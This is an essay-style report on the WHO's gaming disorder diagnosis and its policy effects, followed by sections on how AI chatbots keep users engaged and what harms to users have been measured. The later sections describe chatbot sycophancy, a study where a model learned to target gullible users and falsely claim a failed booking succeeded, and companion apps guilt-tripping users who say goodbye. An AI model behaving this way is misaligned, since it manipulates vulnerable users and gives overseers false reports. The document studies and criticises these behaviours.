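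That is a wide gap, and the design probably made the entry look more reliable than it is, because two doctors who saw a student separately would have had less shared information. The WHO's definition was also no stricter in practice. Across 400 individual judgements, the psychiatrists diagnosed gaming disorder 86 times under ICD-11 and 78 times under the American criteria. They rated the ICD-11 definition easy to use in 90% of cases. The trial shows that trained specialists can apply the entry with moderate consistency, but it cannot show that the students they diagnosed had a distinct illness.

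The evidence on whether the condition lasts gives the WHO less support. Musetti and colleagues report a study by Hong and others in which 60.4% of the people diagnosed had a different diagnosis a year later. The overall rate barely changed, so roughly as many people must have moved into the diagnosis as out of it. Loss of control, which is central to the WHO's definition, was one of the least stable criteria and changed in 55.7%. A review of earlier studies also found that symptoms were often unstable.

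Hong's team thought the large number of mild cases might be responsible, which is plausible because people near a threshold cross it easily. A condition can also come and go and still be a disorder, as depression does. But ICD-11 normally requires the pattern to last a year, and many of the people researchers have counted as cases may have been going through a bout of heavy play. Nagata and colleagues conclude that problematic gaming can persist and impair functioning in a subset of people, which is a much smaller claim than the headline prevalence rates imply.

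### Is gaming the illness or a way of coping?

Many people with gaming problems also have depression, anxiety or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Such overlap is common among mental disorders, but critics worried that gaming might be a response to the other condition, so that a doctor who treated the gaming would be treating the wrong thing. Van Rooij and colleagues suggested testing this by treating the depression or anxiety first and seeing whether the gaming problem went away.

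Rumpf and colleagues answered by comparing gaming with alcohol use. Someone with post-traumatic stress may start drinking to relieve it and become dependent, and the dependence then needs its own treatment. That treatment may even have to come first, since depression often eases once a patient stops drinking. The American diagnostic manual treated drug and alcohol problems as secondary to other disorders until 1980. Rumpf and colleagues also cited a study in which stressed young adults who used games to cope had more symptoms of gaming disorder than those who used other negative ways of coping.

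The analogy shows that a habit can begin as coping and become a disorder. Whether gaming does so is a factual question, and the study of stressed adults fits either view. Rumpf and colleagues also mention reduced grey matter in excessive gamers, but such differences may have preceded the gaming. The evidence Musetti and colleagues describe is somewhat better, because differences in brain connectivity linked to craving for games were reversible after successful treatment.

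The evidence on the other side is no more decisive. Van Rooij and colleagues cite preregistered research, some of it by Andrew Przybylski, that found no direct link between gaming disorder symptoms and health over time. Christopher Ferguson and others later analysed a survey of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and concluded that gaming problems were better understood as a consequence of mood disorders and ADHD. This appears to be the same survey that critics had said was overused. Bowden-Jones told the Royal College that her worst cases involved existing vulnerabilities or a disrupted family, but that some parents brought in children with no other condition, who had been just as driven at sport or schoolwork. There may be several routes into problem gaming, in which case coping would explain only some patients.

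### Stigma and moral panic

Aarseth and colleagues feared that the diagnosis would stigmatise millions of children who play normally and give parents and governments a reason to control them. They pointed to military-style "gaming-addiction camps", where there were reports of abuse and no evidence that the treatment worked.

Rumpf and colleagues replied that the same argument would remove binge eating disorder from the ICD, because it might stigmatise people who eat a lot. They thought leaving out a real condition did more harm than listing it. Their reply is sound if the condition and its burden are well established, as they are for eating disorders, but the critics disputed that for gaming. Bowden-Jones had a better answer. Some of her gambling patients had stolen to pay for their habit, and they were relieved to learn that they were ill. However, a label that helps patients can still harm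 healthy teenagers whose parents have read about it in the news.

The critics also suspected that the diagnosis was a product of moral panic, an exaggerated public fear of something new. There are grounds for the suspicion. In the 1990s the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg invented "Internet Addiction Disorder" as a parody of the American manual and was alarmed when people identified with it. A clinical report from 1991 described boys who wet themselves because they would not leave their Super Mario games, and who recovered once they "learned to use the pause button". Rumpf and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that panic drove the WHO's decision, and they were right that the claim is almost untestable. Panic can increase the number of people who think they are addicted, but a boy who has dropped out of school still needs help.

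### Acting before the science settles

Both sides appealed to caution. Van Rooij and colleagues asked the WHO to "err on the side of caution" and wait. Rumpf and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventive measures. That principle is hard to apply here because a diagnosis is also an intervention and has side effects of its own.

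Unlike the American manual, ICD-11 has no place for provisional diagnoses. This made waiting harder, because the choice was closer to all or nothing. Van Rooij and colleagues took this as a reason to leave gaming disorder out. They argued that a person does not need a "family disorder" to see a family therapist, and that clinics for gamers could grow without a code, as services for bereaved people had. That is optimistic where insurers pay only for recognised disorders. According to GCP.Network, a site for clinicians who use ICD-11, doctors before 2019 recorded gaming patients under mood, gambling or impulse control disorders, which led to inconsistent care.

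How much evidence the WHO needed depends on what it was claiming. To justify a code that lets doctors record and treat badly impaired patients, it needed to know that such patients existed and that doctors could recognise them. Clinics had shown that the patients existed, and the Chinese trial gave modest support to the claim that doctors could recognise them, though only after the vote. For that limited purpose, clinical need was a good enough reason to act, provided the definition required impairment, so that few healthy people would be misdiagnosed. The critics were right about the borrowed symptoms and the poor quality of much of the research, but their case against a narrow definition was weaker than their case against the literature as a whole.

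Calling the condition an addiction was a further claim, and the WHO's advisers were divided over the evidence. According to the Royal College, members of the WHO's working group on impulse control disorders suggested in 2014 that the evidence was insufficient. The entry still went ahead under the addiction experts. Brain studies that find similarities with gambling disorder give the classification some support, but the WHO could have listed gaming disorder outside the addictive disorders, as it did with compulsive sexual behaviour.

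## What did the diagnosis change in practice?

The strongest argument for the diagnosis was that having a code would make it easier for doctors to help badly affected gamers. By late 2026 it had given clinicians and researchers a common definition, and India and China had based clinical guidance on it, but it had led to few new services. Its most visible effect was a political fight in South Korea, which still had not adopted the diagnosis. Governments restricted games during these years, but mostly for reasons that predated the diagnosis or were unrelated to it.

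### Clinics and care

In 2016 the WHO collected accounts from 14 countries of how their health systems dealt with problematic internet use, including gaming. Care specific to such use was scarce, largely for lack of money. Informants from the Americas complained that public funding for treatment was limited because the ICD had no code for these problems. *A Synthesis of Treatment Practices, Facilitations, and Barriers* (2026) updates six of those accounts to 2024, which allows a rough comparison of care before and after the diagnosis.

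| Country | Care available | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | One outpatient clinic for adults, which has added a unit for adolescents | Primary care staff lack the training to recognise the disorder |
| Canada | Group treatment in Ontario; outpatient centres and individual therapists elsewhere | No formal training in behavioural addictions; funding differs by province |
| China | A 2019 expert consensus on prevention and treatment | Too few specialists and no dedicated funds |
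| India | Two main clinics and national treatment guidelines from 2020 | No comprehensive programme |
| Malaysia | Four mental health institutions that treat behavioural addictions | No clear budget |
| Switzerland | A specialist centre in Geneva and training for health professionals | Too little psychotherapy for children and adolescents |

In all six countries, awareness and prevention had grown more than treatment. The synthesis calls this an "implementation paradox", in which research on gaming disorder multiplied while clinics, care pathways and trained staff lagged behind.

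The diagnosis explains only part of what the table shows. Its influence is clearest in India, where researchers have approved detection tools based on the ICD-11 criteria and the health ministry has guidelines for clinicians on how to begin treatment in line with ICD-11. But Sophia Achab's centre in Geneva long predates the vote, and much of Canada's provision grew out of gambling treatment. None of the six accounts describes new insurance coverage as a result of the entry, although a code was supposed to address complaints about coverage. The Swiss authorities were still studying what the diagnosis had changed.

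Even this modest picture may be too favourable. Eight of the original 14 countries supplied no update, and countries with an active specialist were probably more likely to send one. Most of the informants had also written the 2016 accounts, and some, including Achab, run services they describe. The pandemic came between the two rounds and increased demand for treatment, so even a new clinic would not be clear evidence that the diagnosis had an effect.

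The gaming disorder clinic that England's health service opened in London in October 2019, under Henrietta Bowden-Jones, is a better candidate for an effect of the diagnosis. It opened five months after the vote, and a health service can more easily justify a clinic for a recognised illness. But Bowden-Jones was already describing young gamers and their parents to the Royal College of Psychiatrists the year before, so the need for a clinic predated the vote.

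The effect on research is easier to trace. 成田's *ゲーム障害（主にオンラインによる）の罹患率に関する探索的研究*, a Japanese study of how common gaming disorder is, belongs to a government-funded project on applying ICD-11. The study's rationale is that gaming disorder is now an official diagnosis but Japanese data on it remain scarce. Problematic online gaming was common among the minors in its general-population sample, and it was associated with depression, anxiety and lower wellbeing. Problematic gaming is a looser category than the diagnosis, so the number of people in Japan with the disorder itself is still unknown.

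### South Korea's dispute

South Korea keeps its own list of diseases, the Korean Standard Classification of Diseases (KCD), which the national statistics office revises about every five years. The government set up a council of officials and outside experts to consider adding gaming disorder, but it met 11 times in five years and made no progress. Adoption might have been a formality, because Article 22 of the Statistics Act ties the KCD to the WHO's list, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Game Addiction = Disease' Introduction Approaches*.

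In South Korea, the Ministry of Health and Welfare and many psychiatrists support adopting the code, while the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, the games industry and an association of players oppose it. Supporters argue that games act on the brain's dopamine circuits, and that scans of heavy gamers show abnormalities in the same places as scans of drug addicts, according to a legal essay on the dispute, *게임질병코드 이슈를 헌법적 관점에서 봐야 하는 이유* (황, 2022). Games earned US$5.13 billion in exports in 2024, more than half of the country's cultural exports, according to *Gamers and Regulators Clash in South Korea Over Game Addiction* (Heewon, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *When 'Game Over-Immersion = Disease' Classification* reported a forecast that adopting the code would lead to the loss of 12 trillion won in production and 80,000 jobs.

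In 2024, five years after the WHO's vote, both sides took the argument to the legislature and the public. Kang Yu-jung, then an opposition member of parliament, proposed a bill that would loosen the duty to follow international classifications and require the statistics office to consult experts and interested parties first (The Korea Times, 2024). Bizhankook's *Heated Debate Over Introduction of 'Gaming Disorder' Disease Code* describes sharply opposed views at the first public hearing to bring the ministries and experts together.

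Political opinion then turned against the code. In July 2025 Chae Hwi-young, the nominee for culture minister, said that the scientific basis was insufficient and that a broad social consensus had to come first (Park 2025, *Culture minister nominee wary of labeling gaming disorder as disease*). In October President Lee Jae-myung told games executives that games were not addictive substances. He said an earlier government had let China overtake the Korean industry by classing games with drugs as one of "four major addictions" (Asia Business Daily, *First On-Site Meeting with the K-Game Industry*).

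That complaint concerns a policy older than the diagnosis. Before the WHO revived the argument in 2019, South Korea had passed its Shutdown Law, which kept under-16s off online games at night, and a bill on gaming addiction had failed, according to MIT Technology Review. The WHO gave supporters a new authority to cite.

Korean gamers did not have to wait for the code to get help either. About 40 of the country's 60 regional addiction centres already deal with gaming, according to Heewon. The Korea Game Users Association says they have no legal authority to do so, because the Mental Health and Welfare Act lists alcohol, drugs, gambling and the internet but not games. The law thus names the internet, which the WHO rejected as a basis for diagnosis, and omits gaming, which the WHO chose. In June 2025 the association filed a petition with 1,761 supporters asking the health ministry to remove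 gaming from its addiction work, and the ministry replied 200 days late.

A disease code might not make funding for this kind of care more secure. In July 2026 뉴스토마토's *약물·알코올 중독 느는데…서울시, 중독 사업 예산 축소* (2026) reported that Seoul had cut the budget of an addiction programme by 38%, from 279 million to 172 million won. Since 2013 the programme had sent about 20 counsellors, themselves recovered from addiction, to centres across the city's 25 districts. It covers alcohol, drugs, gambling, and internet and gaming problems. The city made the cut even though alcohol dependence and pathological gambling have had disease codes for decades.

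Predictions of when the KCD would include gaming disorder slipped from 2025 to the middle of 2026, and by October 2026 the question was still undecided. That month Lee Jang-joo, a psychologist who chairs the ruling party's subcommittee on the issue, published a column in 전자신문, *어떤 증거가 나오면 의견을 바꾸겠는가* (2026), asking what evidence would change each side's mind. He is hardly neutral. Inven Global's *Dr. Lee Jang-joo on Gaming Disorder* introduces him as an adviser to the games industry and a board member of the Game Culture Foundation.

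Lee proposes six tests for the code. Most revisit old scientific disputes, such as whether gaming causes the difficulties and whether they last. One is more useful here, which is whether a separate code would help people recover better than existing support does. Nobody has the data to answer that, in Korea or in the six countries of the WHO comparison. Lee also argues that a serious problem need not be a disease, since nobody would treat a low birth rate as one. This is true but settles little, because a low birth rate is not a condition that one person brings to a doctor.

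### Adoption elsewhere

Other countries have been slow for more routine reasons. In early 2026, the United States had not yet scheduled its own version of ICD-11. In March 2026, a project funded by Japan's health ministry was still developing an introductory guide to the classification (末永, 2026, *ICD-11 の正しい理解と普及のための入門ガイドの開発*). These delays affect the whole of ICD-11, so they are not evidence of either government's view of gaming disorder, but they do limit what the diagnosis can have changed. Hospitals that still use an older edition cannot report cases under code 6C51, so the international statistics that were meant to be one of the diagnosis's main benefits will take years to build up.

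### Limits on playing time

China introduced the world's strictest limits on gaming soon after the WHO's vote, but the timing alone doesn't show that the vote prompted them. In late 2019 its National Press and Publication Administration limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., and capped their spending. In August 2021 it cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. The rule applies to companies, which may not serve minors at any other time.

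Neither notice cites the WHO or its diagnosis. Both refer to children's health and schooling and to strong public concern, and the 2021 notice mentions parents in particular. The vote may have made the policy easier to defend, but Chinese regulators had been restricting minors' play since 2007 and had not needed a diagnosis to start. The rules also depend on age and playing time rather than symptoms, so a child who plays for two hours on a Tuesday breaks the limit without showing any sign of illness, while an adult with severe gaming disorder is not restricted.

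The Japanese prefecture of Kagawa cited the WHO's recognition of gaming disorder as a disease in the preamble to its ordinance on internet and game addiction, which took effect in April 2020. The ordinance calls on parents to set rules for children under 18 and suggests limits of 60 minutes of gaming on school days and 90 minutes on other days. It carries no penalties. A student challenged it as unconstitutional, and the Takamatsu District Court dismissed the case in 2022.

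Kagawa's ordinance is the clearest example of a government using the diagnosis to justify a rule, but it took little from the definition. Its 60-minute limit cannot have come from ICD-11, and it covers internet use, which the WHO had left out. The ordinance also asks companies to regulate themselves, including on payment systems that encourage players to gamble. That request concerns game design, but companies can ignore it without legal penalty.

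South Korea, by contrast, abolished its Shutdown Law with effect from 1 January 2022, the day ICD-11 came into force. If the diagnosis had pushed governments towards limits on playing time, South Korea would have been an easy place for it to happen, because it already had such a law and its health ministry supported the code.

### Loot boxes and the design of games

Governments have regulated loot boxes more than any other design feature of games, mostly through gambling and consumer law. Belgium's Gaming Commission decided in April 2018, a year before the WHO's vote, that paid loot boxes in several popular games broke the country's gambling law. It had to establish that players were staking money on chance, but it did not have to show that any of them was ill.

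South Korea regulates loot boxes as consumer protection, requiring publishers to disclose the odds of winning each item. On 1 October 2026, while adoption of the disease code was still stalled, the National Assembly strengthened the rule (곽, 2026, *해외 게임사 국내대리인 지정 실효성 강화*). Anyone who disobeyed an order to correct a breach already risked up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. The amendment also lets the culture minister have internet services block or restrict the game, according to the law firm Yulchon, which describes the change as user protection (문, 2026, *대리인 지정 의무 강화 게임법 통과*). The culture ministry, which has resisted calling heavy gaming a disease, therefore enforces one of the stricter rules on how games make money.

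Enforcing such a rule takes inspectors rather than doctors, and South Korea has too few. According to *불법 환전 재발·해외 게임사 관리 사각지대* (곽, 2026), only 18 of the games regulator's 24 posts for loot-box investigators were filled in October 2026. The regulator made 128 checks in January 2025, compared with an average of 1,280 a month from February to November. A member of parliament blamed the regulator's reliance on short-term contracts.

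Brazil is a partial exception to this pattern because a health argument there led to a rule on design. It has banned paid loot boxes for children and adolescents, and according to the six-country synthesis, the ban rests on public health and child protection, not gambling law. But the synthesis does not trace the ban to the WHO's diagnosis, and it describes the law as disconnected from wider health policy, with no provision for treatment.

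European legislation shows no clearer influence from the diagnosis. *Mapping policies related to problematic usage of the internet* (Larrain, van Kessel and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 legally binding instruments in seven countries: the Netherlands, Spain, Hungary, Lithuania, Portugal, Estonia and Switzerland. It counted gaming as a form of problematic internet use and found no law that dealt with such use directly. The laws were about data protection, cybersecurity, telecommunications and markets, and affected compulsive use only incidentally. The search left out national strategies without legal force, so it would miss effects of the diagnosis such as a prevention plan. On this evidence, none of the seven countries appears to have imposed binding rules on game design because of the diagnosis.

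### The industry's response

In January 2018 the Entertainment Software Association, which represents American games publishers, urged the WHO to reverse course on the diagnosis. It denied that games were addictive and said the label "recklessly trivializes" conditions such as depression. After the 2019 vote, trade bodies from several regions jointly asked the WHO to reconsider. They mainly argued that the evidence was too weak, a view many independent researchers shared.

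Some products did change, but the pressure came from sources other than the diagnosis. In August 2019, at a US Federal Trade Commission workshop on loot boxes, the ESA announced that Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo would require games on their consoles to disclose loot-box odds. The choice of venue suggests that publishers were worried about consumer regulators. In China, the government ordered publishers to check players' identities and block minors at set times.

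Despite some hostility, the games industry and the WHO still cooperated. In March 2020, less than a year after the vote, games companies launched a campaign with the WHO's support that encouraged people to stay at home during the pandemic and play together online.

The heavy commercial losses that the Korean games industry feared remain a forecast. Heewon reports that investment in Korean games fell by 14% in 2024 and blames regulatory uncertainty for part of the fall. South Korea had not adopted the gaming disorder code, so the code itself cannot have caused the fall. Uncertainty about the code might have, but Heewon offers little evidence beyond one anonymous developer, who said two engineers had left for Singapore.

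## How do AI products keep people engaged?

A chatbot can end up encouraging people to keep using it without anyone having decided that it should, because much of its behaviour comes from training on what people liked. Companies then deliberately add features such as memory, personas and notifications, just as a games publisher has to decide to put loot boxes in a game.

### Training on what people like

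Developers first train a language model to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, they usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reviewers see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies by how much people would probably like them. They then train the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

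Training chatbots on human ratings has a weakness, because people like agreement. If reviewers sometimes prefer a reply that endorses a mistake to one that corrects it, the reward model learns that preference and training can strengthen it. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF. In it, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its replies before this training, and that reviewers prefer the endorsement to a correction 55% of the time. The usual formula for turning choices into scores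 then gives endorsements a score 0.2 higher than corrections. After training, the model endorses the mistake in 34% of replies if β is 1, 54% if β is 5, and 76% if β is 10. If reviewers had preferred the correction 55% of the time, training with a β of 5 would have cut the rate to 14%.

Whether training on human ratings (RLHF) makes a chatbot more sycophantic depends on the reviewers and varies by question. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the top-scoring reply from a larger batch made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023)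 also reported mixed effects for the preference model behind Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic chatbot. RLHF does not always produce flattery, but a reward model that favours the wrong answer this often is a poor safeguard against it.

Agreement is most likely to bring people back when they want personal advice, which, unlike a factual question, often has no right answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to that likelihood,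 so people seem to be drawn by the agreement itself.

The experiments measured what people intended to do after a brief exchange, not whether they came back. Obvious flattery can put people off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, describes many who found the praise irritating and a few who felt dependent on it. Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". Agreement probably works best on people who don't recognise it as flattery.

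### Training on users' own ratings

Companies can also train on ratings from users, such as clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users over several rounds. In one setting, users wanted a therapist-like chatbot to approve of a harmful plan, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

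The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from background details that portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave everyone else sensible advice. A company that tested such a model on typical users would see nothing wrong. Ordinary safety training barely reduced the behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

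These users were artificial, and the researchers wrote some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such people are. It shows that training can find them even when they are rare.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

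The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's release tests did not catch this because none of them measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

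This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. Nothing in it suggests that OpenAI was trying to make conversations longer. The company used people's approval both to train the model and to justify releasing it, so a model that wins approval by agreeing with people will easily pass the release check.

### Reasons to come back

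Memory lets a chatbot refer to earlier chats, which makes it more personal and supportive, according to research cited in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026). It also makes leaving harder, because a user who switches to another chatbot has to start again. OpenAI said that memory had sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A persona gives users someone to return to. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots in a few months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and someone who is already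 absorbed is probably more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking.

Voice makes a persona more lifelike, but its hold on people may not last. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) cites a study in which voice chats eased loneliness at first, but the benefit faded. It also compares chatbots' daily streaks and regular prompts to the reinforcement mechanisms of games. Streaks, which count consecutive days of use, and unprompted messages both give people a reason to open the app even when they have nothing to say. A message to a chatbot also always gets an immediate reply, unlike a social media post, which may get none.

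Different features seem to keep different people engaged. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes three groups of users. Some are immersed in fictional worlds, helped by tools for customising characters and running several chats. Others are attached to a companion that is always agreeable and may put emotional pressure on them to keep their account. The third group cannot stop asking questions and is drawn by instant answers. Instant answers are hard to call a trick, since they are also why chatbots are useful.

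### Answering a goodbye

The best experimental evidence of a feature that keeps people chatting is about how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, depending on the dataset, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

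They then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, or that the companion would suffer. Others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

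| App | Carried adverts | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The usually quoted average of 37.4% covers the first five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. The farewells were scripted, but the replies came from the real apps and appeared after only four exchanges, before any relationship could have formed.

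One experiment tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. In it, 1,161 American adults talked to an AI companion built for the study. After 15 minutes, each participant sent a goodbye and got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. On average, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after a neutral reply. When the companion said it had "one more thing" to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After an appeal to guilt, they stayed 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

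Manipulative replies to a goodbye drew up to 14 times more messages than neutral ones, a ratio that is so large because hardly anyone kept chatting after a neutral goodbye. The manipulative replies added about 80 seconds. The result is important because people did not enjoy the chat more, and their extra messages were traced to curiosity and anger. In 75.4% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite while saying so. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the manipulative replies had the same effect whether people had chatted for five minutes or fifteen.

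In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Needy and coercive replies scored 70 and 74 out of 100, against 46 for a neutral one. The hook, which was the most effective tactic, scored 43, no worse than neutral. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. Those who do notice are less susceptible, according to the abstract of a talk he gave for the HBS AI Institute (2026).

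The participants were paid, were new to the chatbot, and took part in only one session, so the experiments cannot show whether hooks create a habit. The researchers also don't know why the apps reply this way. Developers may have instructed the apps to do so, or the behaviour may have come from training, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

### Who pays for the conversation

Each message from a flat-fee subscriber adds to the company's costs, so the company wants renewals, not long chats in themselves. Advertising gives it more reason to want extra use, since each conversation is another place to show an advert. Companion apps sell a relationship and make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in some cases, adverts. De Freitas and colleagues argue that all of these business models benefit from longer use.

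The paper's own audit gives mixed support to the idea that adverts are to blame. The two worst apps carried adverts, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five offenders. Replika and Character.ai carried none and had higher rates than Chai. Six apps are too few to settle the question, and only one of them, Flourish, sold no premium add-ons.

ChatGPT has moved towards advertising since February 2026. By the end of August, adverts were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026). Plus and Pro customers see no adverts, and free users can turn them off but must view them to get the higher daily message limit, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

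NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue to put accuracy first. The worry is reasonable. However, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can pay for views or for clicks, and the system picks adverts partly by what the user seems to want. The incentive is therefore not simply to lengthen every chat, since a user comparing washing machines probably earns OpenAI more than one who is chatting because they are lonely.

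### Time spent and usefulness

As with gaming, long hours do not by themselves show that anything is wrong. A programmer may spend all day with a chatbot because it writes good code. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes using chatbots for learning from using them for emotional support, but the same product serves both purposes. Work accounted for 32.2% of consumer requests to ChatGPT in OpenAI's latest figures, down from 51.6%, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Requests outside work include many useful ones, so this share does not measure dependence either.

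A better test is whether the product tries to keep users after they say they want to stop, as manipulative farewells do. A tool that people use heavily because it is useful lets them leave when they have finished.

By that test, OpenAI's stated aims are mostly sound. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. The post says OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence of usefulness. This is a weak point, because someone who depends on ChatGPT emotionally also returns every day.

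After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when trial users were happy, and to try some models on volunteers first. By August 2025 it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its published example showed a message asking whether this was a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither labelled as a way to stop.

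## What harm to chatbot users has been measured?

Researchers have measured harm to chatbot users, but the average effects are small, and the most serious cases are the ones they understand least. The harms fall into four kinds:

- compulsive use, which a person cannot control
- emotional reliance, meaning attachment that displaces other relationships or makes losing the chatbot distressing
- delusions or crises, such as psychosis or suicidal planning, in which a chatbot may play a part
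- loss of skills that people stop practising because a chatbot does the work

The evidence is strongest for emotional reliance, moderate for loss of skills and weak for compulsive use. Experiments show that a chatbot's design can increase attachment, but they don't show that the attachment makes people ill. Delusions and crises occur among chatbot users, but nobody has shown how often chatbots cause them.

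### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In early 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of ChatGPT. One was a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

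The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after allowing for their earlier scores. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomise how long people chatted. Lonely people may chat for longer, or a bad month may cause both longer chats and worse scores.

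The randomised comparisons gave milder results. For the same amount of use, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, though the advantage disappeared among heavy users. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could choose their topics freely. These comparisons are not purely experimental, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the voice itself affected. People with the expressive voice chatted for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people with text.

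The personal topics were also very different from ordinary use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that, in a trial of the same design, emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people given personal topics and 9.6% among people who chose their own topics.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month across the whole trial. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, was responsible. The trial is also a poor guide to people who chat for hours a day, because even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

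In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked at ordinary use. They analysed over 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, using language models as classifiers that each answered a narrow question, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

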